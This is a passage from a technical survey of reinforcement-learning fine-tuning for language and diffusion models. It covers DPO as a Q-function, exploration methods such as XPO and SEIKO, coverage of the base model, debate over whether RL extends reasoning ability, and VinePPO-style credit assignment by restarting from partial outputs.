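The posterior also doesn't express uncertainty about which response is best. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, stress that the link between control and inference applies to systems that are already known. In one version of their example, a player repeatedly chooses among ten options. One gives a reward of 1, eight give slightly less, and the last gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. A player with many rounds ahead should try the last option once to learn which it is. But its expected reward is 0, so tilting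 a uniform policy by expected rewards at β = 0.5 selects it only about 1.5% of the time. The formula leaves out the value of information. This is harmless when a program can compute the reward of any response, but not when developers are still learning what raters want.

### The language model as a Q-function

Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

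r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_base(y) ) + β log Z.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this identity to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The usual formula for comparisons depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the term that no program can calculate cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[π(y₁)/π_base(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π_base(y₂)] ),

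where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). DPO adjusts π until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. For example, if training has doubled the probability of y₁ and halved that of y₂, then at β = 0.5 the formula predicts that raters prefer y₁ two times in three. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the difference, PPO searches for the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, whereas DPO uses the formula for that optimum to eliminate the reward.

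Zhang applies the same identity to numerical rewards. His method adjusts the policy until the two sides of the equation match as closely as possible on sampled responses. The responses may come from an older copy of the model, which then replaces the base model in the formula. This suits training systems where many machines generate text while the model is being updated.

DPO's inventors derived it for whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues extend the identity to single tokens. With a reward only at the end, the formula for π*(a | s) gives

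β log( π*(a | s) / π_base(a | s) ) = V*(sa) − V*(s).

Each log-ratio is the change in soft value that the token causes. In the worked example, choosing method B adds 0.45 and then answering correctly adds 0.21. Choosing method A subtracts 0.09, and then answering correctly adds 0.75. The changes on each route sum to 0.66, which is the reward of 1 minus the initial soft value of 0.34.

In RL, a Q-function gives the value of each action in each state. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to obtain probabilities. The optimal policy has the same form, with Q*(s, a) + β log π_base(a | s) as the score. Rafailov and colleagues therefore describe any language model as the optimal Q-function for some reward. They also prove that each reward function corresponds to exactly one such Q-function, using the fact that transitions are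 deterministic and no partial response can occur twice in an episode. Their result guarantees that a matching reward exists, but not that it is the reward the raters had in mind.

They looked for evidence in a model with 2.8 billion parameters that DPO had trained on comparisons of complete summaries. In one test, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The altered words stood out in the log-ratios, although no rater had marked individual words during training. This is encouraging but rests on a few examples.

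The identity also simplifies search, because the response with the best KL-penalised reward is the one with the highest probability under the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. Keeping five raised their model's win rate against reference summaries by 10–15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse.

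### Chance outside the policy's control

The closed formula fails when chance intervenes between an action and the next state. Suppose a policy can take a sure reward of 0.5 or a lottery ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. At β = 0.1, the formula values the ticket at

0.1 · log(0.1 · exp(10) + 0.9 · 1) = 0.77.

The ticket is worth 0.1, its average payout, because the buyer cannot influence the draw. If the base policy picks each option half the time, tilting by the wrong value produces a policy that buys the ticket 94% of the time and earns 0.13 on average. With the correct value, the policy buys it 2% of the time and earns 0.49.

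Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the error to the Bayesian calculation. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of events as well as those of actions. Everyone who won a lottery bought a ticket and was lucky in the draw, but this is no reason to buy a ticket. The calculation treats the policy as if it could influence the draw, subject to a penalty, so it favours risky actions with a small chance of a high reward.

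Levine corrects this by holding the transition probabilities fixed, so that Q*(s, a) is again the plain average of V* over the possible next states. The logarithms and exponentials then no longer cancel, because the exponential of an average is not the average of the exponentials. A planner therefore has to alternate between soft maxima at its own decisions and plain averages at chance events, which is feasible for backgammon, instead of taking a single average over complete games.

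In text generation, 0.77 is the right value for a partial response that the base model completes correctly 10% of the time. The randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens, so fine-tuning can make it choose a correct continuation every time. The KL penalty for this change is 0.1 · log(1/0.1), or 0.23, which reduces the reward from 1 to 0.77. A method that used the base model's average reward would value this partial response at 0.1 and prefer one with a certain reward of 0.5. Zhou and colleagues criticise two earlier methods for using such averages to steer language models. When a model calls tools, the formula remains exact only if the text so far determines each tool's output, a condition that Zhang states explicitly.

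### Why the formula survives in diffusion models

Uehara and colleagues define the action in each denoising step as the entire next image. Under this definition, drawing the fresh noise is part of the policy rather than randomness in the environment, so the derivation for text carries over with images in place of tokens.

If the action is only the network's mean, the noise lies outside the policy. The formula still holds in the limit of very small steps, because the network can push the image in any direction in which the noise could have moved it. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, write the process as

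dX = (b + σu) dt + σ dB.

Here b is the direction in which the base model moves the image, dB is random noise, and σ sets its size. The *control* u is the change that fine-tuning makes. Because σ multiplies both the control and the noise, the KL penalty is the integral of ½|u|² over time.

For a single pixel value over a short time h, the noise has a standard deviation of σ√h, and the control shifts its mean by σuh. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. This gives u²h/2, in agreement with the integral. The control can therefore produce any outcome the noise might have produced by chance, with a larger penalty for less likely outcomes. Before multiplication by β, the penalty is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation and 4.5 for a shift of three.

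This use of matched noise and control comes from *path-integral control*, which the physicist Bert Kappen introduced in 2005. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues credit him with the formula for the optimal value as an average over the uncontrolled process. Emanuel Todorov developed a discrete-step counterpart, *linearly solvable* decision problems, in which a controller chooses the next state's probabilities directly and incurs a KL penalty for departing from what the system would do on its own. The name refers to the equation for exp(V*/β), which is linear because it contains an average where the Bellman equation has a maximum. Machines often violate the assumptions. For example, wind can push a car sideways, but its engine cannot. Generative models fit the assumptions much better, with the base model as the uncontrolled system.

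The starting noise is an exception, because the program usually draws it from a fixed distribution that fine-tuning does not change. If A and B in the worked example were two kinds of starting noise instead of two methods, fine-tuning could still raise their success rates to 45% and 92%, but it could not make B more common. Overall success would then be 50% instead of 57%, and the images would not follow the tilted distribution. If the program adds no noise after the start, the control has no effect.

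Tang removes this bias by also tilting the distribution of the starting noise, which requires sampling from the new distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead change the amount of noise at each step so that the finished image is statistically independent of the starting noise. They call this a *memoryless* schedule. Every starting point then has the same soft value, so the starting distribution doesn't need to be tilted.

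How large the bias is in practice depends on the sampler. *DEFT* (2024) shows that the bias is exponentially small for a standard type of diffusion model, in which the starting noise retains almost nothing of the image. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) examines samplers for which a memoryless schedule would need unlimited noise at the start, which makes the computation unstable. Practitioners therefore use other schedules, and the paper proves that none of them reproduces the tilted distribution exactly, even for normally distributed data.

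## Exploration: learning the reward and searching for good outputs

One reason to explore in RL is to gain information that no computation could supply. A newcomer to a town has to eat at its restaurants to find out which ones are good. Another reason is to search a space whose rules are known. A person solving a printed maze can see every wall but still has to look for the way out, which a fast enough computer would find at once.

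A robot in an unfamiliar building needs both kinds of exploration, because it has to learn where the doors lead before it can look for a route. Known dynamics remove the first step. If a language model's developers didn't know what each token does when added to a response, they would have about 128,000 effects to learn for every partial response. But they still have to learn which responses raters prefer, and good responses are still hard to find when they are rare.

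If a program can check answers quickly, the remaining difficulty is searching for outputs with high reward. Developers also have to decide which outputs are worth paying to evaluate when the reward comes from people or laboratory tests.

### Learning what raters prefer

The original DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it learns little about responses unlike those in the set. *Online DPO* collects new comparisons during training. In each round, the current model writes two responses to a prompt, a rater picks the better one, and training fits the model to all the comparisons so far. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration, because the method does not favour responses that differ from those already rated.

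They prove that passive exploration can fail even with one prompt and two possible responses, if the base model gives the better response a very low probability. The data contain no evidence in favour of that response until it appears in a comparison. For any β below about 0.087, there is a base model with which every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds may fall short of the optimum by at least 1/8. This period lasts about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The probability of this failure does not shrink as β does.

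Foster and colleagues express this limit in terms of *coverage*, which is how much probability the base model gives to good outputs. Their coverage coefficient C is the largest value of π*(y)/π_base(y) over all prompts and responses, where π* is the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. A large C means that the base model rarely produces something that the optimal policy produces much more often. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, online DPO can need an amount of feedback on the order of

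min{ C, exp(R_max/β) }.

The exponential is an upper bound on C because the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z, and Z is at least 1 when no reward is negative. Suppose β is 0.1, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. The upper bound is then about 22,000. If the base model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts, C is about 960. If it answers correctly once in a million attempts, C is about 21,500, close to the bound. In the second case, always answering correctly would incur a KL penalty of 1.4, which exceeds the reward of 1, so the optimal policy answers correctly only about 2% of the time.

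Xie and colleagues propose a method called XPO, which adds one term to the quantity that online DPO minimises:

α · Σ log π(ỹ).

The sum runs over responses ỹ that the base model wrote in earlier rounds, and α is a positive number. Minimising this term lowers the probability of the base model's typical responses, which leaves more probability for others. XPO also has the rater compare a response from the current model with one from the base model. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current model can prevent the method from exploring properly when β is small.

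The added term implements *optimism*, a standard principle in RL theory. An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that fits its data. If that view is right, the reward is high, and if it is wrong, the results help to correct it. The link to log-probabilities comes from the formula for the optimal policy, which gives the soft value of a prompt as

V* = r(y) − β log( π*(y) / π_base(y) ).

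So if a policy gives a familiar response less probability than the base model does, it implies a higher soft value, as if much better responses existed elsewhere. At β = 0.1, halving the probability of a response raises the implied value by 0.07. The DPO part of the objective limits this optimism by penalising policies that disagree with the raters' choices.

The number of comparisons XPO needs to come within ε of the optimum grows in proportion to 1/ε² and to *coverability*. Coverability measures how well the best single distribution would cover all the policies that training can represent, whereas C measures how well the base model covers the optimal policy. In the problem with two responses, a fair coin covers every policy to within a factor of 2, however rarely the base model gives the better response. XPO's guarantee therefore avoids the factor of exp(1/β) that can arise with online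 DPO. For policies that depend linearly on d features of a response, Foster and colleagues find that the required feedback is on the order of d²/ε².

The guarantee has other limitations. The error bound contains a factor of exp(2R_max), so the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of that factor, which is about 55 for R_max = 1 and 160,000 for R_max = 3. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the usual formula for comparisons. When one response is far better than another, raters almost always choose it, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. Coverability can also be as large as the number of possible responses if the model can represent very different policies. Finally, the added term makes the objective hard to minimise, and Foster and colleagues know of no proof that an efficient algorithm can minimise it.

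XPO's guarantee holds for any problem with deterministic transitions, because the formula for V* then holds for each response separately. The transition rule does not have to be known.

In a small test, Xie and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, using another model instead of human raters. XPO scored 27.2 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9 for the same procedure without the added term. On AlpacaEval 2, the scores were 29.4 and 27.3. They caution that repeating a training run with a different random seed can change such scores by 3 to 4 points, so these differences are weak evidence that the term helps.

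Developers often also have old comparisons. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) mixes a sample of these into each round of an XPO-style method. This provably reduces the number of new comparisons needed, even if the old ones would produce a poor policy on their own.

### Rewards that come from a laboratory

Laboratory measurements can be even more expensive than human comparisons. A biologist who wants a brighter fluorescent protein can use a diffusion model to propose amino acid sequences, but must run an experiment to measure how brightly each protein glows. Many possible sequences do not form a working protein, so exploring at random would waste most of the measurements.

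Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, propose a method called SEIKO for such cases. Each round has three steps:

1. Generate outputs from the current model and measure their rewards.
2. Fit a reward model r̂ to all the measurements so far, and estimate a margin of error ĝ for each possible output.
3. Fine-tune the diffusion model to maximise r̂ + ĝ, with KL penalties for moving away from the base model and from the previous round's model.

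One version estimates uncertainty by training several networks on random resamples of the data and using their highest prediction. Adding the uncertainty bonus ĝ makes the method optimistic because it favours outputs whose rewards are still uncertain. The penalty for moving away from the base model confines exploration to outputs that the base model can produce, which are mostly realistic images or plausible proteins.

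Known dynamics are useful in the third step. The denoising process is a program, so the computer can generate any number of outputs and score them with r̂ + ĝ without new measurements. In their tutorial on fine-tuning diffusion models, Uehara and colleagues contrast this with ordinary PPO, which uses the measured rewards directly to update the diffusion model. SEIKO uses those measurements only to learn the reward, then updates the model by planning.

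If the true reward is always within ĝ of r̂, then r̂ + ĝ is never below the true reward and never more than 2ĝ above it. From this, Uehara and colleagues prove that SEIKO's average shortfall relative to any other policy is at most twice the average ĝ of the outputs it generates. Each round therefore either produces nearly optimal outputs or measures outputs whose rewards are highly uncertain, which reduces the uncertainty. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the shortfall after K rounds is on the order of d/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

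SEIKO was tested on a fluorescent protein 237 amino acids long, with a limit of 2,000 measurements, and on images from Stable Diffusion, with a limit of 15,360. In both cases, a network trained on a large existing dataset supplied the measurements in place of a laboratory or human judges.

| Method | Fluorescence | Aesthetic score of images |
|---|---|---|
| All measurements first, then fine-tuning | 3.66 | 7.22 |
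| PPO with a KL penalty | 3.63 | 6.13 |
| Several rounds, without ĝ or the penalty towards the previous model | 3.62 | 6.24 |
| SEIKO, with ĝ from a linear model | 3.84 | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, with ĝ from resampling | 3.87 | 7.77 |

Collecting data in several rounds did not help on its own, since the version without ĝ did worse than collecting a single large batch. But that version also lacked a KL penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of SEIKO's gain comes from optimism.

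Later methods keep the uncertainty bonus but change how they plan with it. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses a different fine-tuning algorithm and reports higher image scores than SEIKO for the same number of reward queries. *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026) steers a pretrained model by adding the bonus during image generation.

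### The cost of search

Foster and colleagues measure how much search is needed by counting *sampling calls*, which are responses drawn from a model, whether or not anyone scores them. They count reward queries separately. Their results concern policies that tilt the base model by a weighted sum of d features of the response. A language model roughly fits this description if training changes only its last layer.

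They prove a lower bound on sampling calls. With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough features, any algorithm in this framework needs at least on the order of

min{ C, exp(1/(2β)) }

sampling calls, unless it queries the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses. In the case used for the proof, there is one hidden good response. An algorithm can draw about C responses from the base model until the good one turns up. Or it can guess the feature weights that would make the good response likely, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with d.

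The bound also applies to XPO. XPO may need few comparisons, but if the base model has poor coverage, computing its updates must take many sampling calls. Good coverage is therefore needed to keep the amount of computation reasonable, even though it isn't needed to learn from little feedback.

Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm needs little feedback and comes close to the lower bound on sampling. It assumes that the difference in reward between two responses is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. In the first phase, it draws many pairs of responses from the base model but queries their rewards only if they differ in a way that earlier pairs do not cover. For example, if politeness is a feature, the algorithm queries a few pairs that differ in politeness and then skips further pairs of this kind. The number of reward queries in this phase has a fixed limit, however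 many pairs the algorithm draws.

In the second phase, SpannerSampling estimates the weights, tilts the base model by the estimated reward, and queries the rewards of new responses to improve the estimate. It treats the difference in reward as zero wherever the first phase left it uncertain, so that a poor estimate cannot misdirect the search. The number of reward queries grows with d² and does not depend on C, while the number of sampling calls grows in proportion to C. The finished policy uses rejection sampling, so each response takes up to about C draws from the base model.

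Foster and colleagues also argued that methods like XPO cannot match this result. XPO explores only with policies of the form it trains, whereas SpannerSampling also filters those policies' outputs. They proved that no method restricted in XPO's way can be efficient in both feedback and running time if a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, is true. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a proof verified by the proof-checking program Lean, so the theorem no longer rules out an efficient method of this kind. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the statement given to Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound that still contradicts the hypothesis.

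The refutation does not make XPO practical. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem about XPO may also follow from a weaker assumption. The lower bound in terms of coverage does not depend on the hypothesis.

### Checking each step

Search takes much less computation if a program can evaluate unfinished outputs. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability 1/4, and one wrong step ruins the result. A complete attempt succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, so a program that can score only finished solutions needs 4¹⁰, or about a million, attempts on average to find a correct one. If the program can check each step, it can retry that step until it is right before moving on. Each step takes four tries on average, for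 a total of 40 single-step tries. A single check halfway reduces the million complete attempts to about 2,000 half-solutions, 4⁵ for each half.

The checker does not have to be perfect. If it accepts every correct step and one in ten wrong steps, about 77% of the accepted steps and 7% of the completed solutions are correct. If the program starts again whenever the final answer is wrong, it needs about 420 steps on average, still far fewer than a million attempts of ten steps each.

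The saving comes partly from the checker, which supplies information that the final score does not, and partly from the known transition rule, which lets the program return to the last correct step and try again. Being able to return to an earlier step is also useful for assigning credit.

Even when only complete responses receive a reward, exploring token by token can reduce the sampling needed for search. Foster and colleagues show this with a multi-turn version of SpannerSampling, which works backwards from the last token. It learns the value of nearly complete responses first, then uses these values to evaluate earlier choices. In the ten-step example, the number of samples it needs would depend on the coverage ratio for a single step, which is 4, instead of the ratio for the whole solution, which is 4¹⁰.

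This result requires no checker, but it assumes that the optimal policy's next-token probabilities are the base model's probabilities adjusted by a weighted sum of known features. Values learned from some partial responses then carry over to others. The assumption may not hold even if the reward is a weighted sum of features. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

Without a reliable checker, it is harder to decide which partial solutions to develop. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget of attempts between finding new approaches to a problem and refining the most promising one. If the model chooses the best approach 30% of the time, nine attempts include it with about 95% probability. With a budget of 16, that leaves seven attempts for refinement, which helps only if the best approach succeeds at least about 2.3 times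 as often as an average attempt. If the model chooses the best approach only 5% of the time, reaching the same probability takes 59 attempts, well over the budget of 16.

Choraria and colleagues tested eight versions of three model families on 1,024 very difficult mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. When an attempt failed, one method branched off at the tokens where the model had been least certain, and another prompted the model to criticise its attempt and try again. Both methods mostly matched or improved on independent attempts for models that had already gone through instruction or RL training. For base models, they made little difference or made results worse. The researchers' explanation is that base models spread their attempts over many approaches, so concentrating on a few loses good ones. They acknowledge that differences in prompts, data and sampling settings may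 also have affected the results.

### Evidence on coverage

The theory predicts that training and search succeed only if the base model gives good outputs enough probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise for best-of-n sampling. For a good policy π and a model π̂, they define

Cov_N = the probability, for a response y drawn from π, that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N.

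A lower Cov_N is better. Suppose π always gives the correct answer, while π̂ gives it with probability 1/50 on 90% of prompts and 1/5,000 on the rest. Then Cov₁₀₀ is 10%. With 300 attempts per prompt, π̂ almost always produces the answer at least once on the easier prompts, but does so only about 6% of the time on the others. Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n sampling to do well with on the order of N samples. They say its role in RL algorithms such as GRPO is less well understood.

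The usual measure of pretraining, how well the model predicts the next token on average, can be misleading about coverage, because the average can improve while the probability of a few rare but important responses falls. Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph reasoning task and found that coverage sometimes got worse even though average prediction kept improving throughout training. For large N, coverage was the better predictor of whether at least one of N attempts would succeed.

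Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how the base model's probabilities affect RL by changing them directly. In one experiment, the researchers used RL to reward models for producing a particular film quotation. Before RL, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often and another to avoid it, and left a third unchanged. The table shows how many times each copy produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts, before and after RL.

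| Model | Probability raised | Unchanged | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

The largest model failed completely without help because its unchanged copy never produced the quotation. Low probabilities are an obstacle for GRPO because when every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy. A group of eight responses contains a success about 25% of the time at a success rate of 3.5%, but only about 4% of the time at 0.5%.

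Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with a reward that depended only on the final answer, and once with a reward that also included partial credit, which a second language model awarded for five intermediate results.

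| Share of 128 attempts that were correct | Probability raised | Unchanged | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After RL, final answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After RL, with partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

When only the final answer was rewarded, the result was either 86% or 10%, depending on the starting probability. Partial credit removed this difference, as the ten-step example suggests. The copy that had learned to avoid the answer still did not recover with partial credit, although its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it was reaching some of the intermediate results.

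The starting probability only partly explains the results. An unchanged model with a success rate of 3.5% learned the quotation perfectly, while one with a rate of 3.9% made little progress on the mathematics problem. The experiment also covers only one problem, and the researchers knew its useful intermediate results in advance. Partial credit is much harder to define for problems nobody has solved.

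### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches language models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve. They usually measure this by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Much of the debate refers to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* As Clay and colleagues summarise it, RL-trained models did better when k was small, but base models caught up as k grew.

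For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%. But in 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A, so average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

*AGPO* (2026) treats this as the normal effect of RL on reasoning. It argues that RL makes correct solutions more likely without creating new ones, so developers should improve pass@1 while protecting pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to a lack of reward signal. If no sampled solution to a problem is correct, training has nothing to reinforce, and these are the problems where the model most needs new methods. The paper concludes that training needs additional structure, such as a curriculum,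 before the reward becomes informative.

Random rewards provide further evidence that improvement can come from the base model alone. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 math prompts with random rewards, and its math scores rose. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so training must have strengthened tendencies the model already had. The same training reduced an OLMo 3 model's score on school math problems from 86% to about 32%.

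Other studies find that RL does make some unsolved problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but the average hid this progress because other problems that the base model had solved were lost, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The study also limited training updates to one difficulty level at a time, measured by the number of successes in eight attempts. Updates from the hardest level, with no successes, raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks. Updates from easier levels could lower it, and the easiest levels tended to cause the largest declines. On this account, much of the damage comes from continuing to train on problems that the model already solves.

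The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from ProRL, a project on prolonged RL training. The range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike the training data, but levelled off on others. The survey attributes many of the apparent contradictions to differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

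Some of the disagreement is about what "beyond" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. By this definition, RL can hardly ever expand the boundary of a model that writes a single uninterrupted response. A language model gives every token a positive probability, so it can produce any response within the length limit unless the sampler excludes unlikely tokens. The KL-penalised optimum only reweights responses that the base model can already produce.

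In practice, the number of attempts matters more than whether a probability is exactly zero. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 10%. In 256 attempts, the base model has a 0.3% chance of solving it, so RL appears to have taught the model something new. In a million attempts, the base model almost certainly solves it, so RL appears only to have made the model more reliable. Either way, RL raises a user's chance of getting a solution in ten attempts from 0.01% to about 65%.

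Clay and colleagues present their partial-credit result as evidence that RL can teach behaviour almost absent from the base model. Their mathematics problem is a weak example, because a model that succeeds in 3.9% of attempts has a pass@128 of over 99%. The result is better evidence about how fast RL learns than about whether it can teach new abilities.

The ten-step example suggests how training could still go far beyond what the base model would produce in any practical number of attempts. The base model gets the first five steps right about once in a thousand attempts. If RL rewards those steps, the model can learn to get them right almost every time. The probability of a complete solution then rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and further training can find and reinforce it. Progress at each stage depends on the current model's coverage, and the base model's coverage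 sets only the starting point. If only the final answer were rewarded, training would have to start from the one attempt in a million that succeeds.

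## Credit assignment by restarting from a partial output

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before a program checks its answer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME. The checker then returns a single number, and GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage. If a solution fails because of one wrong step, training also makes the correct steps less likely, and there can be many of them. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, found that the first error came after the 50th step in more than 60% of the failed solutions they examined.

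Because the transition rule is known, a program can measure each step separately by returning to any point in a response and letting the model continue from there several times. A step helped if the model succeeds more often when it continues from just after the step than from just before it.

### What uniform credit costs

Let V(s) be the average reward when the current model continues from the partial response s. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(s) is the probability of success. Unlike the soft value V*, V depends on the current model and includes no KL penalty. The advantage of a step is the change in V that it causes. The table shows an invented solution in which the second step contains the main idea.

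| | Prompt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success from this point | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Advantage of the step | | 0 | +0.55 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Credit under GRPO, before rescaling | | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.70 |

In text generation, each step leads to exactly one next state, so the difference between the values before and after a step measures only the effect of that step. In backgammon, the difference would also include the luck of the dice.

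The four advantages add up to 0.70, which is the final reward minus the value of the prompt. GRPO estimates this total and gives all of it to every step. Each step's credit is still correct on average. For example, step 1 receives +0.70 in the 30% of cases where the model goes on to succeed and −0.30 in the other 70%, so its average credit is 0, as it should be. But this credit has a standard deviation of about 0.46, so training needs many samples for the errors to cancel. Better credit assignment mainly reduces this noise, which should make learning faster.

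### VinePPO

Most RL environments, including those that use the standard software interface Gym, allow resets only to the starting state. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, point out that a language model's developers can reset to any state by giving the model the partial text again. Their method changes only how PPO calculates advantages:

1. The model writes a response, and a program divides it into reasoning steps.
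2. From the beginning of each step, the current model writes K continuations, and a checker scores them. The default is K = 9.
3. The average score estimates V at that point.
4. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. Every token in the step receives this advantage.

For a solution with ten steps, this takes 90 continuations. VinePPO uses them only to measure values and trains on the original response.

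The estimates are right on average for any K, but they are noisy when K is small. If the probability of success is 0.5 both before and after a step, the estimated advantage is typically off by about 0.24 with K = 9 and about 0.71 with K = 1. The error with K = 1 is larger than the 0.5 error from uniform credit. The noise disappears once the outcome is settled. When every continuation succeeds, VinePPO gives the remaining steps an advantage of zero, whereas GRPO continues to reward them. In experiments with K = 1, 3 and 9, accuracy increased with K, and training became faster overall even though each update took longer.

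Ordinary PPO trains a value network to predict V instead of sampling continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared such a network's predictions with the average reward of 256 continuations from each point, using the DeepSeekMath 7B model and competition problems from the MATH dataset. The network's errors grew over the course of a solution, while VinePPO's shrank. They also tested whether the network gave the highest value to the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, it did so little more often than the 20% expected from guessing.

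The same kind of network explained 70–90% of the variation in outcomes, a good score on a standard measure of fit. A network can score well on this measure by predicting which problems are easy, even if it can't distinguish a good next step from a bad one. PPO relies on the network to make that distinction.

VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and three other methods on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its advantage was larger on MATH, which is harder. The table compares the speed of VinePPO and PPO on the same hardware.

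| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration | Up to 5 times longer | Up to 2 times longer |
| Updates needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time needed to match it | 3.0 times less | 1.51 times less |

PPO and VinePPO differed only in their value estimates, and the researchers had tuned the other settings for PPO, so the result is good evidence that PPO's credit assignment limited its performance. However, the models were small and the problems had fairly short solutions. Longer solutions need more and longer continuations.

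Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the usual practices in RL suit agents that start with random behaviour. Such an agent improves quickly from almost any feedback, so collecting more experience helps more than refining each update. A pretrained language model is already capable, which makes careful updates more worthwhile.

### How exact a restart is

Giving the model its partial text again restores the state exactly, because the state is the text. The probabilities the model computes may still differ slightly from the original ones, because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, which changes with how the software groups its work.

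Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect at tokens where the model had been nearly undecided between two options. For each token, Matteson compared the success rates after the chosen option and after the alternative. In the main test, with four continuations per option, repeating the measurement changed the sign of the difference in 15% of cases when the continuations started from the stored original computation, and in 34% when they started from the text. Most of these changes were to or from a difference of exactly zero, which is common with so few continuations.

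The errors seem to cancel on average, so they have little effect on methods that average over many steps. A method that selects individual tokens by their estimated effect is less reliable, because a second run may select different tokens. When Matteson switched to software whose rounding does not depend on the grouping, all the differences disappeared. They came from the policy's arithmetic, and the transition rule was exact.

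### Restarting at the first error

VinePPO samples the same number of continuations at every step, although its developers found that most steps hardly change the probability of success. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an algorithm could gain by restarting only where a better choice exists.

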